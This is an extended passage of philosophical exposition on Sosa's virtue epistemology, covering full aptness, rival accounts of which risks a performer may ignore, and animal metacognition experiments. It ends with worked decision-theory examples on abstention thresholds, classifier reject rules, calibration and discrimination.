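The new grade lets Sosa respond to the dilemma about barns. He can accept that full aptness does not require safety, and argue that we are reluctant to say Simone "really" knows because her knowledge is insecure. The same explanation would cover the traveller. Sosa adds that we rarely demand security in ordinary life. If Simone flies a mission with her squadron, the other pilots can still predict what she will do by treating her as someone who knows what is around her.

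Gómez-Alonso argues that the view does not bring the safety requirement back. He compares Simone with a counterpart who is in no danger of simulation. The counterpart's achievement is less fragile but no better, and both pilots deserve full credit.

A default assumption can be entirely proper and still be false most of the time. Simone is usually in the simulator, so she is usually wrong when she takes herself to have hit a real target. Nobody can blame her for this, but an officer who knows about the tests would be foolish to count the hits she reports as real.

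### Rules that sustain a practice

Carter agrees that an athlete may ignore some dangers, but rejects Sosa's way of identifying them. In his main example, the basketball player Stephen Curry is practising free throws in an arena around midnight and has made 112 in a row. Outside, a beaver has gnawed almost through a utility pole. If it bites the left side next, the pole will bring down the power lines and black out the arena. It bites the right side instead, so the pole comes to rest against a concrete barrier and Curry makes his 113th shot in good light.

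In a second version there is no beaver, but lactic acid has built up in Curry's muscles almost to the point where he would become unreliable. He scores without knowing how close he is to that point. Sosa's account implies that only the first shot is fully apt. Carter agrees with both verdicts but argues that the theory of background conditions cannot support them.

One problem with Sosa's definition is that it counts some conditions both as background conditions that an agent may ignore and as conditions he should watch for. It gives no rule for choosing between the two, so the choice is arbitrary. An athlete cannot be in good shape without normal atmospheric pressure, because he needs to breathe, so normal pressure is a background condition. But a fall in pressure can stiffen his joints, and he should watch for such changes in his condition. Similarly, a chess player cannot be alert without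 a normal level of glucose in her blood, so this too is a background condition. Yet professional players monitor their glucose during games that can last six hours, and it counts as negligent not to.

Sosa might appeal to his remark that an earthquake is "no concern of an athlete as such", and say that performers must attend to whatever concerns their kind of performer. This raises the problem of demandingness, because while it is fairly clear what concerns a basketball player as such, an inquirer is in principle concerned with everything. She could then ignore almost no risks, and hardly any of her beliefs would be fully apt.

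Carter looks instead to the rules that sustain a practice. He borrows a definition from the philosopher John Turri: a rule sustains a practice if people keep following it because of the value they achieve by doing so. Some of these rules are primary, such as "don't shoot when you are too tired". Others are derivative, which means that they tell a player to do what someone disposed to obey the primary rule would do, such as "look out for the familiar signs of tiredness".

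He then defines two classes of risk:

- A risk is practice-relative if an inapt performance would break at least one primary rule that sustains the practice.
- A practice-relative risk is *de minimis*, or too trifling to bother with, if following the derivative rules that sustain the practice cannot easily make the performance safer from it.

According to Carter's theory, de minimis normativism, a fully apt performer may ignore a risk that is either not practice-relative or *de minimis*. The risk of the beaver causing a sudden blackout is not practice-relative, since "don't shoot in the dark" is not a rule that basketball players keep following because of its value. Players do better when they ignore the possibility of a blackout.

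Carter needs the *de minimis* exception because of a third case. Halothane gas leaks through a small hole in the court and makes Curry almost too tired to shoot reliably, without any build-up of lactic acid. If he missed, he would break the rule against shooting when too tired. The familiar signs of tiredness would not alert him to the gas. A portable gas monitor would, but no value in basketball could sustain a rule requiring players to carry one.

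| Risk | Would an inapt performance break a primary rule? | Would following the derivative rules easily help? | May the performer ignore the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout in basketball | No | Not relevant | Yes |
| Lactic acid in basketball | Yes | Yes | No |
| Halothane gas in basketball | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fall in atmospheric pressure in basketball | Yes | No | Yes |
| Low glucose in professional chess | Yes | Yes | No |

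Carter thinks his account also explains blame better than Sosa's. Suppose two people see a surface that looks red. Someone has rightly warned them both that jokesters are about, and one jokester controls the surface and the lighting. He could just as easily have shone red light on a white surface, but he has used white light on a red one. The first person searches carefully for signs of a trick, and the second takes a quick, half-hearted look. The jokester has hidden himself well, so neither finds him.

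Both people form an apt belief, but Carter says neither belief is fully apt. He considers the careful searcher's belief better because she did what someone disposed to rule out the danger would have done. Unlike the other person, she is blameless for falling short of full aptness.

### Applying the account to new cases

Carter's word "easily" leaves some cases undecided. He mentions that halothane occasionally causes difficulty in breathing, which a player might recognise as a sign of tiredness. A player who escaped the danger this way would have been lucky, so Carter does not count ordinary vigilance as easy protection. But if the gas affected the breathing of one player in three, ordinary vigilance would protect many players, and Carter does not say how many it must protect to count as easy protection.

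The jokester is a more serious difficulty. A careful search would not find him, just as checking for the usual signs of tiredness would not detect the gas. The risk of his trick therefore seems to be *de minimis*, which would make the careful searcher's belief fully apt after all. Carter might reply that the searcher should have suspended judgment until she had ruled the trick out. But she would then be following the primary rule, and Carter's test for what is *de minimis* uses only derivative rules.

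His verdict still seems right, because she had a warning. He could justify it by adding that a risk stops being *de minimis* once the agent has a specific reason to fear it. This would bring his account close to Sosa's, in which a sign of trouble cancels a default assumption.

The boundaries between practices are also unclear. Carter judges the chess player by the standards of professional chess, but two friends playing over lunch follow no rule about glucose. A surveyor who values barns for an insurance company may have to walk round each one, while a tourist need not. If surveying and tourism are separate practices, the two could look at the same barn from the same place and only the tourist's belief would be fully apt. That is plausible as a verdict about negligence but harder to accept as one about knowledge, since the surveyor has seen everything the tourist has.

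The rules that people actually follow may also be bad. For much of the nineteenth century, many surgeons operated without washing their hands. Infection could easily ruin an operation, but none of the rules that then sustained surgery required washing. On Carter's account, the risk of infection seems to have been *de minimis*, so a surgeon could have ignored it and still operated fully aptly if the patient recovered through the surgeon's skill.

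A test that weighs burdens against benefits, like the one Sosa's critics propose, gives a different result. Washing took little effort and would have saved many patients, so the risk was worth attending to before surgeons recognised it. We can use Carter's test to judge whether a surgeon met the standards of her time, but a profession that wants to improve those standards needs to weigh burdens against benefits.

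### Whether default assumptions do any work

Sosa also uses default assumptions against radical scepticism. Radical sceptics argue that we know nothing about the world around us because we cannot rule out, for example, that we are brains in vats fed artificial experiences. Sosa compares this argument to disparaging a superb catch because the lights could have failed. He imagines aliens who could trap all of humanity in a simulated world but hold a lottery that gives us a slim chance of avoiding this. We win, and the aliens leave. Sosa thinks we would have kept our ordinary knowledge throughout, although we came very close to losing it.

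In *Sosa on scepticism and the background*, Pritchard (2024) finds part of this view attractive. Because knowledge can be fallible, he thinks it is reasonable to require a person to exclude only the relevant possibilities of error. But he doubts that this idea defeats radical scepticism. Wittgenstein compared our most basic certainties to the hinges on which a door turns, and Pritchard argues that Sosa is wrong to treat these certainties as background assumptions.

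Williams thinks Sosa takes the comparison with sport too far. Officials can inspect a stadium's lights, but no inspection could show that we are not in a simulation. Even in Sosa's story, we could not rule out that the news about the lottery was part of the simulation.

Williams also objects to Sosa's account of reasoning from knowledge that rests on an assumption. Sosa says that during the lottery, I know that I will start my car by pressing a button. I would not start it if the aliens were about to trap me, so it seems that I could deduce that they will not. Sosa replies that this deduction would be circular, because I was assuming its conclusion from the beginning. He adds that we need not know everything on which our knowledge rests. Williams answers that Sosa is still committed to saying that I know I will start the car but do not know that I will escape the simulation, which Williams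 regards as a serious concession to the sceptic.

Sosa's restriction makes sense for ordinary self-monitoring, whether or not it answers the sceptic. A fielder who is sure he will make a catch is already assuming that the lights will stay on, so he cannot treat his confidence as evidence that they will.

Neta (2021), in *Book Symposium on Ernest Sosa's Epistemic Explanations*, challenges Sosa's arguments that knowledge can rest on mere assumptions and that it can be recognisably insecure. He argues that Sosa can distinguish the kinds of knowledge simply by the belief-like attitudes they involve.

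Greco asks whether the assumptions explain anything. Virtue epistemologists have always allowed a person to know things without knowing that the background conditions hold, so Sosa says something new only if he requires her to assume that they hold. But Greco argues that Sosa's answer to the sceptic does not use this requirement. To defend the fielder's catch, Sosa need only say that the fielder did not have to rule out a power failure. In the case of the close escape from the aliens, he need only say that our competences remained in place.

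Williams agrees that the requirement is in some ways implausible. A person can't assume that a strange disaster won't occur without at least having heard of it, and most people may never have heard of brains in vats. He suggests that Sosa introduces the assumptions to explain why we are entitled to ignore the sceptic, not just to observe that we do. Gómez-Alonso thinks the most general assumptions, such as that we are not massively deceived, do not improve any particular belief but make it possible to assess beliefs at all. In defending them this way, he concedes to Greco that they do not explain why one belief is better than another.

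The requirement may matter more for local conditions, such as the lights, if "assuming" something means relying on it while being ready to respond to signs of trouble. Suppose two fielders make the same catch under steady lights, but one would have reacted to a flicker and the other would have ignored it. The second fielder's self-monitoring is worse, although he has neglected no actual warning. The first fielder can be ready to react without thinking about the lights.

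## Whether monitoring requires beliefs about one's own performance

A fielder can be disposed to react to a flicker in the lights without having any belief about his own catching. Sosa's definition of full aptness seems to require that the fielder also be aware that his catch would be apt, and Sosa has usually treated this awareness as a belief. On that view, a creature without beliefs about its own performances has no second-order competence, however sensibly it behaves.

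### Belief, feeling and built-in sensitivity

An archer who lowers her bow at dusk could have monitored her shot in any of three ways. She might have judged that she would probably miss. She might have felt uneasy as she took aim, without thinking about her chances. Or years of practice might have trained her not to shoot in poor light, so that she lowers the bow without thinking or feeling anything about it.

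Someone who sees the archer lower her bow once cannot tell whether a belief, a feeling or a sensitivity built into her archery made her do it, but the three differ in what else they let her do. She can combine a belief with anything else she knows. If her doctor tells her that a new medicine blurs distant objects, she can decide at breakfast not to shoot that day. A feeling usually arises only when she begins the attempt or imagines it, but she can use it in many ways, such as refusing a bet on the shot or asking a companion to take a look. A sensitivity built into her archery helps her only while she is shooting.

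Researchers can give an agent a new task, or a new way to act on its uncertainty, and see whether it copes without further training. The test is imperfect because an agent could pass by having a separate built-in sensitivity for each task.

### The biologist and the grosbeak

Henderson and Horgan (2013), in *Risk sensitive animal knowledge*, accept Sosa's idea that knowledge is true belief explained by a competence. They also agree that a person needs some sensitivity to the risk of error to know something, but they deny that this sensitivity has to be a belief about one's own belief.

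Henderson and Horgan's main example is a biologist who has learned to identify birds at a glance and has also learned which birds live in which forests. In an old Appalachian forest, she sees something move in a tree and is inclined to call it a pine grosbeak. She holds back because her training has made her sensitive to how strange a pine grosbeak would be there. When another bird looks like a summer tanager, she judges that it is one without hesitation. She never forms a belief about how reliable she is in this forest, yet Henderson and Horgan think she knows full well that the second bird is a tanager.

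An example with invented numbers shows why this restraint helps. Suppose a glimpse like hers is ten times as likely with a grosbeak as with a more common bird, but the forest holds a thousand common birds for every grosbeak. Even after her glimpse, the odds are a hundred to one against a grosbeak.

Sosa could reply that the biologist is only using more evidence about birds. "That is unlikely to be a grosbeak" is a thought about the forest, not about her own powers, as "I can't tell from here" would be. Another of Henderson and Horgan's examples avoids this reply. A child learns to recognise plants from slightly older children, who scoff at her mistakes and nod when she is right, but explain little. Her skill comes to allow for poor light and for leaves that hide part of the plant. These conditions affect how well she can see, not which plants are likely to grow there, so she is sensitive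 to the limits of her own performance without having a belief about it.

The same can hold for theories. Henderson and Horgan imagine a scientist who infers that the earth's crust floats on a molten mantle because this would explain the data and the available alternatives would not. He weighs the evidence carefully but never considers how risky this kind of inference is, and he might struggle to describe how he is reasoning.

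If monitoring can be part of a skill in this way, Sosa's distinction between animal and reflective knowledge may not hold. Henderson and Horgan argue that the risk sensitivity needed for knowing full well does not require a belief about one's own belief. They also argue that a belief is not knowledge of any kind if the process that produced it is completely insensitive to signs of error. Animal knowledge would then include the risk sensitivity that was supposed to distinguish reflective knowledge, leaving only one kind of knowledge. A person could still know that her belief is apt, but this would be the same kind of knowledge about a different subject.

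Lepock (2007), in *Metacognition and Intellectual Virtue*, argues that intellectual virtues are capacities to monitor and control one's cognitive processes so that they lead efficiently to significant truths. On this view, a reliable process that nobody monitors or controls is not a virtue.

Henderson and Horgan support the claim that all knowledge needs risk sensitivity by citing the view, widely held among philosophers, that a luckily true belief is not knowledge. They say a lucky belief is just a risky one that happens to be true. But Sosa's cases of façades and fakes seem to be exceptions, because he allows that a lucky observer can have animal knowledge. In the 2011 version, guards take a colour inspector blindfolded into a factory compound once a month to check a red surface. All the red-looking surfaces outside are white ones under red light, but he can never see them. Sosa thinks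 the inspector can have reflective knowledge, while someone who could easily have looked at the fakes has at most animal knowledge.

Henderson and Horgan prefer to say that there is one kind of knowledge and that context determines which risks matter. On their view, the inspector knows because the fakes outside the compound are irrelevant to his job, while the traveller among the barn façades does not know because he depends too much on luck.

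Ordinary opinion about the traveller is less firm than this suggests. Lepock surveyed first-year students at the University of Alberta in 2005, and half said the person in the barn case did have knowledge. Twelve percent changed their answers before handing in the form.

A more serious problem is that the conclusion does not follow from the two claims. A process that is not *utterly* insensitive to error may still be only slightly sensitive to it. For example, the basketball player who does not know where her range ends would presumably still not shoot from the far end of the court. If knowledge of any kind requires a little sensitivity and knowing full well requires a lot, Sosa can keep his distinction as one of degree. In that case, Henderson and Horgan have shown that the distinction should not depend on whether the agent has a second-order belief, but not that Sosa should abandon it.

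### Sosa's answer

*Knowledge, Reflection, and Action* (2015) contains an answer to Henderson and Horgan, though it does not mention them. Sosa insists that assessing epistemic risk is "inherently second-order", because it means assessing how risky it would be to judge that something is so. But he allows the assessment to be quick and subconscious. A driver deep in conversation brakes at a red light intentionally, following a policy she is not thinking about. Similarly, the biologist could be following a policy about when to trust her eyes.

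Both sides accept that the birdwatcher has no conscious thoughts about her reliability, but they disagree about whether her mind represents it unconsciously. Henderson and Horgan say it need not be represented at all. Watching her identify birds would do little to settle this, since both accounts predict that she will hesitate over the grosbeak and not over the tanager.

Sosa's argument from blindsight is better. Some people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet answer questions about objects there far more accurately than chance. Sosa thinks such a person's beliefs fall short if he does not know he has this competence. Suppose his unconscious visual process also adjusts for poor light and partly covered objects. He would then seem to have all the sensitivity Henderson and Horgan ask for, but he could not use it to decide whether to cross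 a road. They might answer that he only guesses and has no belief to assess. But if he came to believe his guesses for no good reason, his belief would still seem to lack something.

Sosa also describes a need that only an explicit belief can meet. A person may remember who directed a film but have forgotten how she learned it. In ordinary life she can rely on her memory without thinking about it. In a courtroom or a laboratory, she will be asked why anyone should believe her, and she has to say how good her memory is for such things. A sensitivity built into her memory might have kept her from error, but it doesn't give her an answer. Her memory may be excellent even though her grounds for trusting it have faded, and Sosa thinks that in these settings she should go by the reasons she now has.

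### Evaluation by feeling

Joëlle Proust, a French philosopher of mind, argues in *The Philosophy of Metacognition* (2013) that humans and a few other species can evaluate their own mental acts without representing them as mental, and even without knowing that they have minds. They do so through what she calls noetic feelings, such as the sense that a name is on the tip of one's tongue or that an answer is not quite right. A person with a name on the tip of her tongue can keep searching for it without forming the thought that her memory contains it.

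Such a feeling responds to how a mental process is running, for instance how easily. *How does metacognition work?*, a short presentation of her account, explains why monitoring should rely on a feeling instead of a statement such as "my memory is weak". A feeling can be more or less intense and more or less pleasant, so it can guide action by degrees. Conscious feelings also provide a common scale for choosing between competing actions with little effort. An animal that is hungry but unsure of a path can weigh its hunger against its unease without describing either.

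In *Metacognition and metarepresentation*, Proust (2007) argues that evaluating one's own thinking differs in structure from representing a thought as a thought. Representations of thoughts can nest without limit, as when I believe that you believe that I am lying. They can also combine freely with other beliefs in inference. Proust argues that metacognition has neither property, but that it has a direct causal link to the process it evaluates, which a representation of someone's thought may not have. For example, if your sister tells me that you are unsure of a name, I can believe her, but I cannot have your tip-of-the-tongue feeling.

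Shea also treats such feelings as a middle form. A feeling about a perceptual decision or an inference is more than a part of that process, because it is about the process and affects its result. But the thinker can have the feeling without reflecting on the process or having a concept of it.

If Proust is right, we can ask whether an animal has a second-order competence without first finding out whether it has a concept of belief. The animal does need a private cue, one that comes from its own processing, and *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* notes that both feeling-like and belief-like metacognition require such cues. Wavering between two options is hard to classify as a private cue, because the animal can feel its own movements but an onlooker can also see them. People also seem to use such behaviour when they report confidence, so an animal's use of a bodily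 cue does not by itself show that its monitoring differs from ours.

### The dolphin, the monkeys and the rats

In 1995 the psychologist J. David Smith and colleagues gave a bottlenose dolphin a pitch test. The dolphin pressed one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone, down to 1,200 hertz. A third paddle let it skip the trial and move on to an easier one. It used this paddle mostly for tones just below 2,100 hertz, which it often confused with the high tone. Human listeners did much the same on this test.

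*Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition* cites the result as evidence that dolphins are aware of what they know. But the dolphin heard the tone before it chose. It could have learned that tones of a certain pitch rarely earn a reward and that the third paddle is the best response to them. In that case, it would be sorting tones into three groups without assessing itself.

Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, removed much of this difficulty by making the animal choose before it saw the test. A rhesus monkey studied a picture on a touch screen. After a delay, it could accept or decline a memory test on two-thirds of the trials and had to take the test on the rest. The test was to pick out the picture from among others. A correct answer earned a favourite food and a wrong one earned nothing, while declining guaranteed a less preferred food.

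The forced trials matter because a monkey could decline often without monitoring anything. Suppose it remembers the picture on 60% of trials and otherwise guesses, with a one in four chance of being right. It will score 70% on forced tests. On the tests it chooses to take, it will score 100% if it declines exactly when it has forgotten, but still 70% if it declines 40% of tests at random. Higher accuracy on chosen tests than on forced ones is therefore better evidence of monitoring than frequent declining.

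Hampton found such a gap. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* reports that his monkeys remembered less and declined more tests after longer delays, but still did well after long delays when they could choose whether to take the test. They also tended to decline the test on occasional trials with no picture to study.

Kornell, Son and Terrace later let monkeys bet after answering. Each monkey saw six pictures, picked out the one familiar picture from a set of nine, and then touched an icon for high or low confidence. High confidence earned a large reward after a correct answer and nothing after an error, while low confidence always earned a small reward. The monkeys chose high confidence more often after correct answers than after errors. But they might have used the speed of their own answers as a cue, which Hampton's monkeys could not do when they made their choice.

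Crystal (2019), in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, describes an experiment in which he and Foote adapted Hampton's design for three rats. A rat heard a noise and had to classify it as short (2 to 3.62 seconds) or long (4.42 to 8 seconds) by pressing one of two levers. A correct answer earned six food pellets and a wrong one none. Before the levers appeared, the rat could sometimes decline the test for three pellets. The rats declined more often when the noise was of medium length, and their accuracy on these noises fell further when they had to take the test than when they chose to.

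The rewards in this experiment make it puzzling that the rats declined tests. A rat that guesses between two levers wins six pellets half the time, an average of three, which is the same as it gets for declining. Since even a guessing rat gains no food on average by declining, an animal that only maximised its average food would have had no clear reason to decline any of these tests. The rats may have declined because they dislike uncertain rewards.

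### Declining without self-knowledge

Crystal at first took the rat results as evidence of metacognition. He changed his mind because of a model that Smith, who led the dolphin study, published with colleagues in 2008. The model reproduces the main results without any component that assesses what the animal knows.

In the model, each stimulus produces an impression that varies somewhat from trial to trial. The tendency to press each lever is strongest when the impression matches the clearest example of its kind, and it falls exponentially with distance from that example. The tendency to decline is constant because declining always earns something, and the strongest of these tendencies determines the response.

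The table applies the model to the rats, using invented numbers. Impressions run from 0 for the shortest noise to 10 for the longest. For an impression of x, the tendency to answer "short" is e^(−x/5) and the tendency to answer "long" is e^(−(10−x)/5). The tendency to decline is always 0.40.

| Impression | Short | Long | Decline | If the rat may decline | If it must answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
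| 3 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.40 | Short | Short |
| 4.8 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.40 | Decline | Short |
| 5.2 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.40 | Decline | Long |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.40 | Long | Long |

If a noise's true position on the scale is 4.5, "short" is correct, but on some trials the rat's impression strays to 5.2. The rat will then answer wrongly unless it can decline. The impression of a noise at 1 almost never strays that far, so the rat does not decline and gains nothing from the option. The model therefore predicts that as the task gets harder, rats will decline more often and the accuracy gap will widen.

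For Hampton's monkeys, Crystal replaces the two curves with one curve showing the strength of a memory as it fades. In this model, the monkey declines the test when the memory is weaker than a constant tendency to decline. The model also accounts for declining on trials with no picture to study, because the monkey has no memory of one.

The psychologist Mike Le Pelley reaches a similar result from the basic principles of associative learning, in which rewards strengthen the responses that lead to them. Crystal reports that Le Pelley's model also reproduces the patterns in Hampton's monkeys and in the rats. The model shows that animals could produce these results without metacognition, though Le Pelley does not present it as an ideal theory of learning.

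The philosopher Peter Carruthers grants animals a richer mental life but still denies that the experiments show self-assessment. On his reading, the dolphin has weak beliefs of roughly equal strength that the tone is high and that it is low. Neither paddle is attractive, so it takes the third. Its beliefs and desires are all about tones, paddles and food, not its own mind. Any unpleasant feeling can motivate the dolphin to escape even if it doesn't take the feeling to be about what it knows.

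### Which controls answer which reading

The critics' explanations are easy to confuse, but a control that rules out one may not rule out another. The simplest is that animals learn which visible or audible stimuli to avoid. Hampton's experiment counts against this because the monkeys chose whether to take the test before the test pictures appeared. They might still have learned to decline after long delays, but the trials with no picture to remember count against that if their delays were no longer than usual. Hampton (2019) argues that some monkey metacognition seems to rest on introspection of private states.

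An animal might also learn through long training to decline particular hard trials. Templer and Hampton (2011) tested this in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness* by moving six monkeys to three new conditions, and the monkeys carried the decline response over. In *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks*, Brown also found transfer between perception and memory, and offers it as provisional evidence for a private cue of uncertainty that serves several tasks. Such a cue would be closer to the feelings Proust describes than to a sensitivity built into one skill.

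In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, monkeys had to remember the order in which two pictures had appeared in a list. When fewer pictures had come between the two, the monkeys did worse and declined more tests. Nothing in the two pictures shows how far apart they were in the list, so a monkey could not identify the hard trials by appearance alone.

Other experimenters delayed the rewards and scrambled their order, so that an animal could not easily learn what declining a given stimulus had earned. Crystal replies that the 2008 model can also account for behavior under these conditions, because the tendency to decline in the model does not depend on the stimulus.

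| Control | Explanation it counts against | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Choice before the test appears | The animal reacts to the test display | A weak memory loses to a constant tendency to decline |
| No picture to study | The animal goes by the length of the delay | The same |
| New conditions or tasks | The animal has learned to avoid particular stimuli | A weak belief or memory leads it to decline in every task |
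| Delayed and scrambled rewards | The animal has learned what declining each stimulus earns | A constant tendency to decline |

Some researchers point to differences between species. Pigeons learn associations readily but have not reliably passed these tests, which might suggest that passing takes more than association. Crystal replies that failure to find an ability does not show that it is absent, and that a better procedure can succeed where an earlier one failed. Capuchin monkeys, for example, adjusted their use of the uncertain response when researchers varied the risk.

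Crystal thinks researchers make better progress by testing specific rival explanations, and he praises a 2014 study by Basile and colleagues. The monkeys in the study could take a memory test immediately or look at the answer again first, and they looked again when their memory was poor. The study compared seven explanations, and the results favoured memory monitoring over rivals such as competition between responses. This is strong evidence that the strength of a memory can guide a monkey's choice, but it does not show that the monkey represents the memory as a memory, so Carruthers's reading is still possible.

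Learning by association is also compatible with monitoring. A monkey could learn from rewards that declining is the better choice when it has a certain private signal, much as a child learns from others' scoffing when to be cautious about plants. Part of the dispute is therefore about what to call monitoring. Nelson and Narens require a meta-level that contains a model of the object-level, and a fixed threshold is hardly a model. Henderson and Horgan require only that a process respond to signs of error. Crystal proposes that supporters of animal metacognition build a computational model of it, so that researchers can look for results that it predicts and simpler models do not.

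### Who can have a second-order competence

On Sosa's account, an agent must represent its own skill, shape and situation, even if only subconsciously. Adult humans clearly do. The monkeys may too, but none of these experiments establishes it, because a monkey can decline a test when its memory is weak without representing how well it would do. Sosa would still credit the monkey with animal knowledge of what it remembers.

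Proust sets a lower standard, which an animal meets if it can feel how its own thinking is going and uses that feeling to decide what to do. The evidence that rhesus monkeys meet it is good, though not conclusive, and the most relevant part is the transfer between tasks. The evidence for the dolphin and the rats is weaker because they could hear the stimulus before choosing. Small children could also meet the standard before they learn to talk about knowing and forgetting.

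Henderson and Horgan attribute the ability most widely, suggesting that training shapes perception in dogs and monkeys in the same way as in us. But they treat the ability as part of the skill itself rather than a separate, higher-level competence, and they hold that knowledge always requires some of it. This fits the biologist well, but it fits less well with a retired archer who can no longer draw a bow yet still judges accurately which shots she could once have made.

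The differences matter most when an agent faces something new. A sensitivity learned from feedback on one task may not detect the risk of failure on another, and a feeling may mislead an agent if an unfamiliar task seems easy. An archer who can form beliefs about herself can reason that she has never shot at this distance and should try a few practice arrows first.

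## When to act and when to hold back

An archer who knows her chance of hitting the target still has to decide whether that chance is good enough to shoot. Her decision should depend on what she would gain from a hit, what she would lose from a miss, and what else she could do with the arrow.

### The threshold

Let b be the benefit of success, c the cost of failure and a the value of abstaining, all in the same units. If the chance of success is p, an attempt is worth pb − (1 − p)c on average. Acting is better than abstaining if

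pb − (1 − p)c > a.

Collecting the terms that contain p gives p(b + c) > a + c, and therefore

p > (a + c)/(b + c).

The fraction on the right is the threshold. The formula applies only when abstaining is worth less than success and more than failure, because otherwise the choice would not depend on p.

An agent who acts and fails ends up a + c worse off than if she had abstained. If she abstains when she would have succeeded, she misses out on b − a. These losses add up to b + c, so the threshold is the loss from wrongly acting divided by that total, or (a + c)/(b + c). It is 0.5 when the two mistakes are equally bad, and 0.9 when wrongly acting is nine times as bad.

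Sosa tells Marshall that Diana may have to accept less risk with her last arrow than with a full quiver. The formula shows why. Suppose a deer is worth 1 to her and losing an arrow does her no harm in itself. With a full quiver, she gains almost nothing by holding back, because she will still have arrows for later deer. So her threshold is close to zero, or somewhat higher if a miss would frighten other deer away.

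A hunter with one arrow left gives up any later shot by taking this one. If she has a 60% chance of meeting a closer deer before dark, and would hit that deer 80% of the time, keeping the arrow gives her a 48% chance (0.6 × 0.8) of hitting a deer later. Her threshold for shooting is therefore 48%, and she should pass up a shot with a 30% chance of hitting. Ten minutes before dark, her chance of meeting a closer deer may have fallen to 10%. Keeping the arrow then gives her only an 8% chance of a later hit, so she should take the same 30% shot.

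Whether to act also depends on what counts as success. Suppose that in a swirling wind Diana would hit through skill 40% of the time and through luck another 10%, and that she should shoot only if her chance of success is at least 48%. She should shoot if she only wants food, since any hit will do, but hold back if she wants an apt shot, which has to hit through skill.

### The reject rule

Engineers use the same rule for machines that classify things. C. K. Chow's paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for a recognition system that may refuse to classify an item. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces the analysis back to Chow's 1957 paper.

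The usual version assigns a loss of 1 to an error, 0 to a correct answer and d to a refusal. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives Chow's rule as refusing whenever the most probable category has a probability of 1 − d or less. The threshold formula gives the same result with b = 0, c = 1 and a = −d. For example, suppose a machine sorts letters by postcode, and having a clerk read an envelope costs a tenth as much as misdirecting it. The machine should then sort only the envelopes it has more than a 90% chance of reading correctly.

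It can be hard to measure the harm from errors and the time spent on human review in the same units. A hospital may not be able to say how many minutes of a radiologist's time a missed tumour is worth. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares Chow's approach with two that avoid this problem. The hospital could set a maximum error rate and let the machine handle as many scans as it can within that limit. Or it could decide what share of the scans the machine must handle and make the error rate on those as low as possible.

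Franc and colleagues prove that all three approaches lead to the same kind of strategy, in which the machine refuses the riskiest cases and may have to choose at random among those exactly at the cut-off. If somebody can set the cut-off separately, the machine only has to rank the cases correctly by risk. But a machine that compares its own probabilities with 1 − d needs those probabilities to be right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when they are wrong, Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and refusals.

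### Calibration and discrimination

A monitor is calibrated if its confidence matches the success rate, so that 80% of the attempts it rates at 0.8 succeed. It discriminates well if it gives higher confidence to attempts that succeed than to attempts that fail, even if its confidence doesn't match the success rate. Psychologists often call discrimination "resolution".

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. (ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from radar engineering.) To draw the curve, a researcher tries every possible cut-off and plots the share of successes above it against the share of failures above it. The area under the curve has a simple meaning. Pick one success and one failure at random, and let q_S and q_F be the confidence the monitor gave to each:

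AUC = P(q_S > q_F) + ½ P(q_S = q_F)

A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a monitor that ranks attempts no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5.

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, depends on both calibration and discrimination. For each attempt, take the difference between the confidence q and the outcome o, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Square the differences and average them over all N attempts:

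Brier score = (1/N) Σ (q − o)²

Lower scores are better. The score can be split into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + r(1 − r)

Here r is the overall success rate. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each confidence level and the success rate at that level. Resolution is the average squared gap between the success rate at each confidence level and r.

Neither the AUC nor the Brier score shows how good a person's monitoring is *for someone of her skill*. Suppose a woman has to say which of two faint lights is brighter. If she sees the lights clearly, she will also find it easier to tell her right answers from her wrong ones. Psychologists use a quantity called d′ ("d-prime") to measure how well she distinguishes the lights. They then calculate meta-d′, the d′ that would produce her pattern of confidence if she judged her answers ideally. If meta-d′ is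 well below d′, her confidence leaves out information she used in answering.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent faces 100 possible attempts, of which 60 would succeed. A success scores +1, a failure −3 and abstaining 0, so an attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is above (0 + 3)/(1 + 3) = 0.75. If she attempts everything, she scores 60 − 120 = −60. If she knew exactly which attempts would succeed, she would make only those and score +60.

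A monitor that gives every attempt a 0.6 chance of success is perfectly calibrated but cannot discriminate at all. An agent who relies on it never acts and so scores 0, because 0.6 is below the threshold.

A better monitor gives 50 of the attempts a 0.9 chance of success and the other 50 a 0.3 chance, and both estimates are accurate. She makes only the first 50 attempts, of which 45 succeed and 5 fail, so she scores 45 − 15 = +30.

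Suppose a monitor sorts the attempts into the same two groups but gives them 0.99 and 0.8. Both numbers are above the threshold, so she attempts everything and scores −60. If it gives them 0.7 and 0.1 instead, she attempts nothing and scores 0.

| Confidence given to the two groups | AUC | Brier score | Attempts made | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 50 | +30 |
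| 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 100 | −60 |
| 0.7 and 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

Calibration and discrimination can therefore fail separately, and the two failures need different fixes. Someone with a record of past attempts can correct for the overconfident monitor by moving the cut-off from 0.75 to, say, 0.9, which brings the total back to +30. No cut-off can fix the monitor that always gives 0.6, because it does not distinguish between attempts.

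An agent who follows a calibrated monitor makes the better choice on average at every level of confidence. She therefore does at least as well as she would by always acting or never acting, even if the monitor is poor at telling successes from failures in advance. An agent who follows an overconfident monitor can do worse, as in the example, where she would have done better to ignore it and stay at home.

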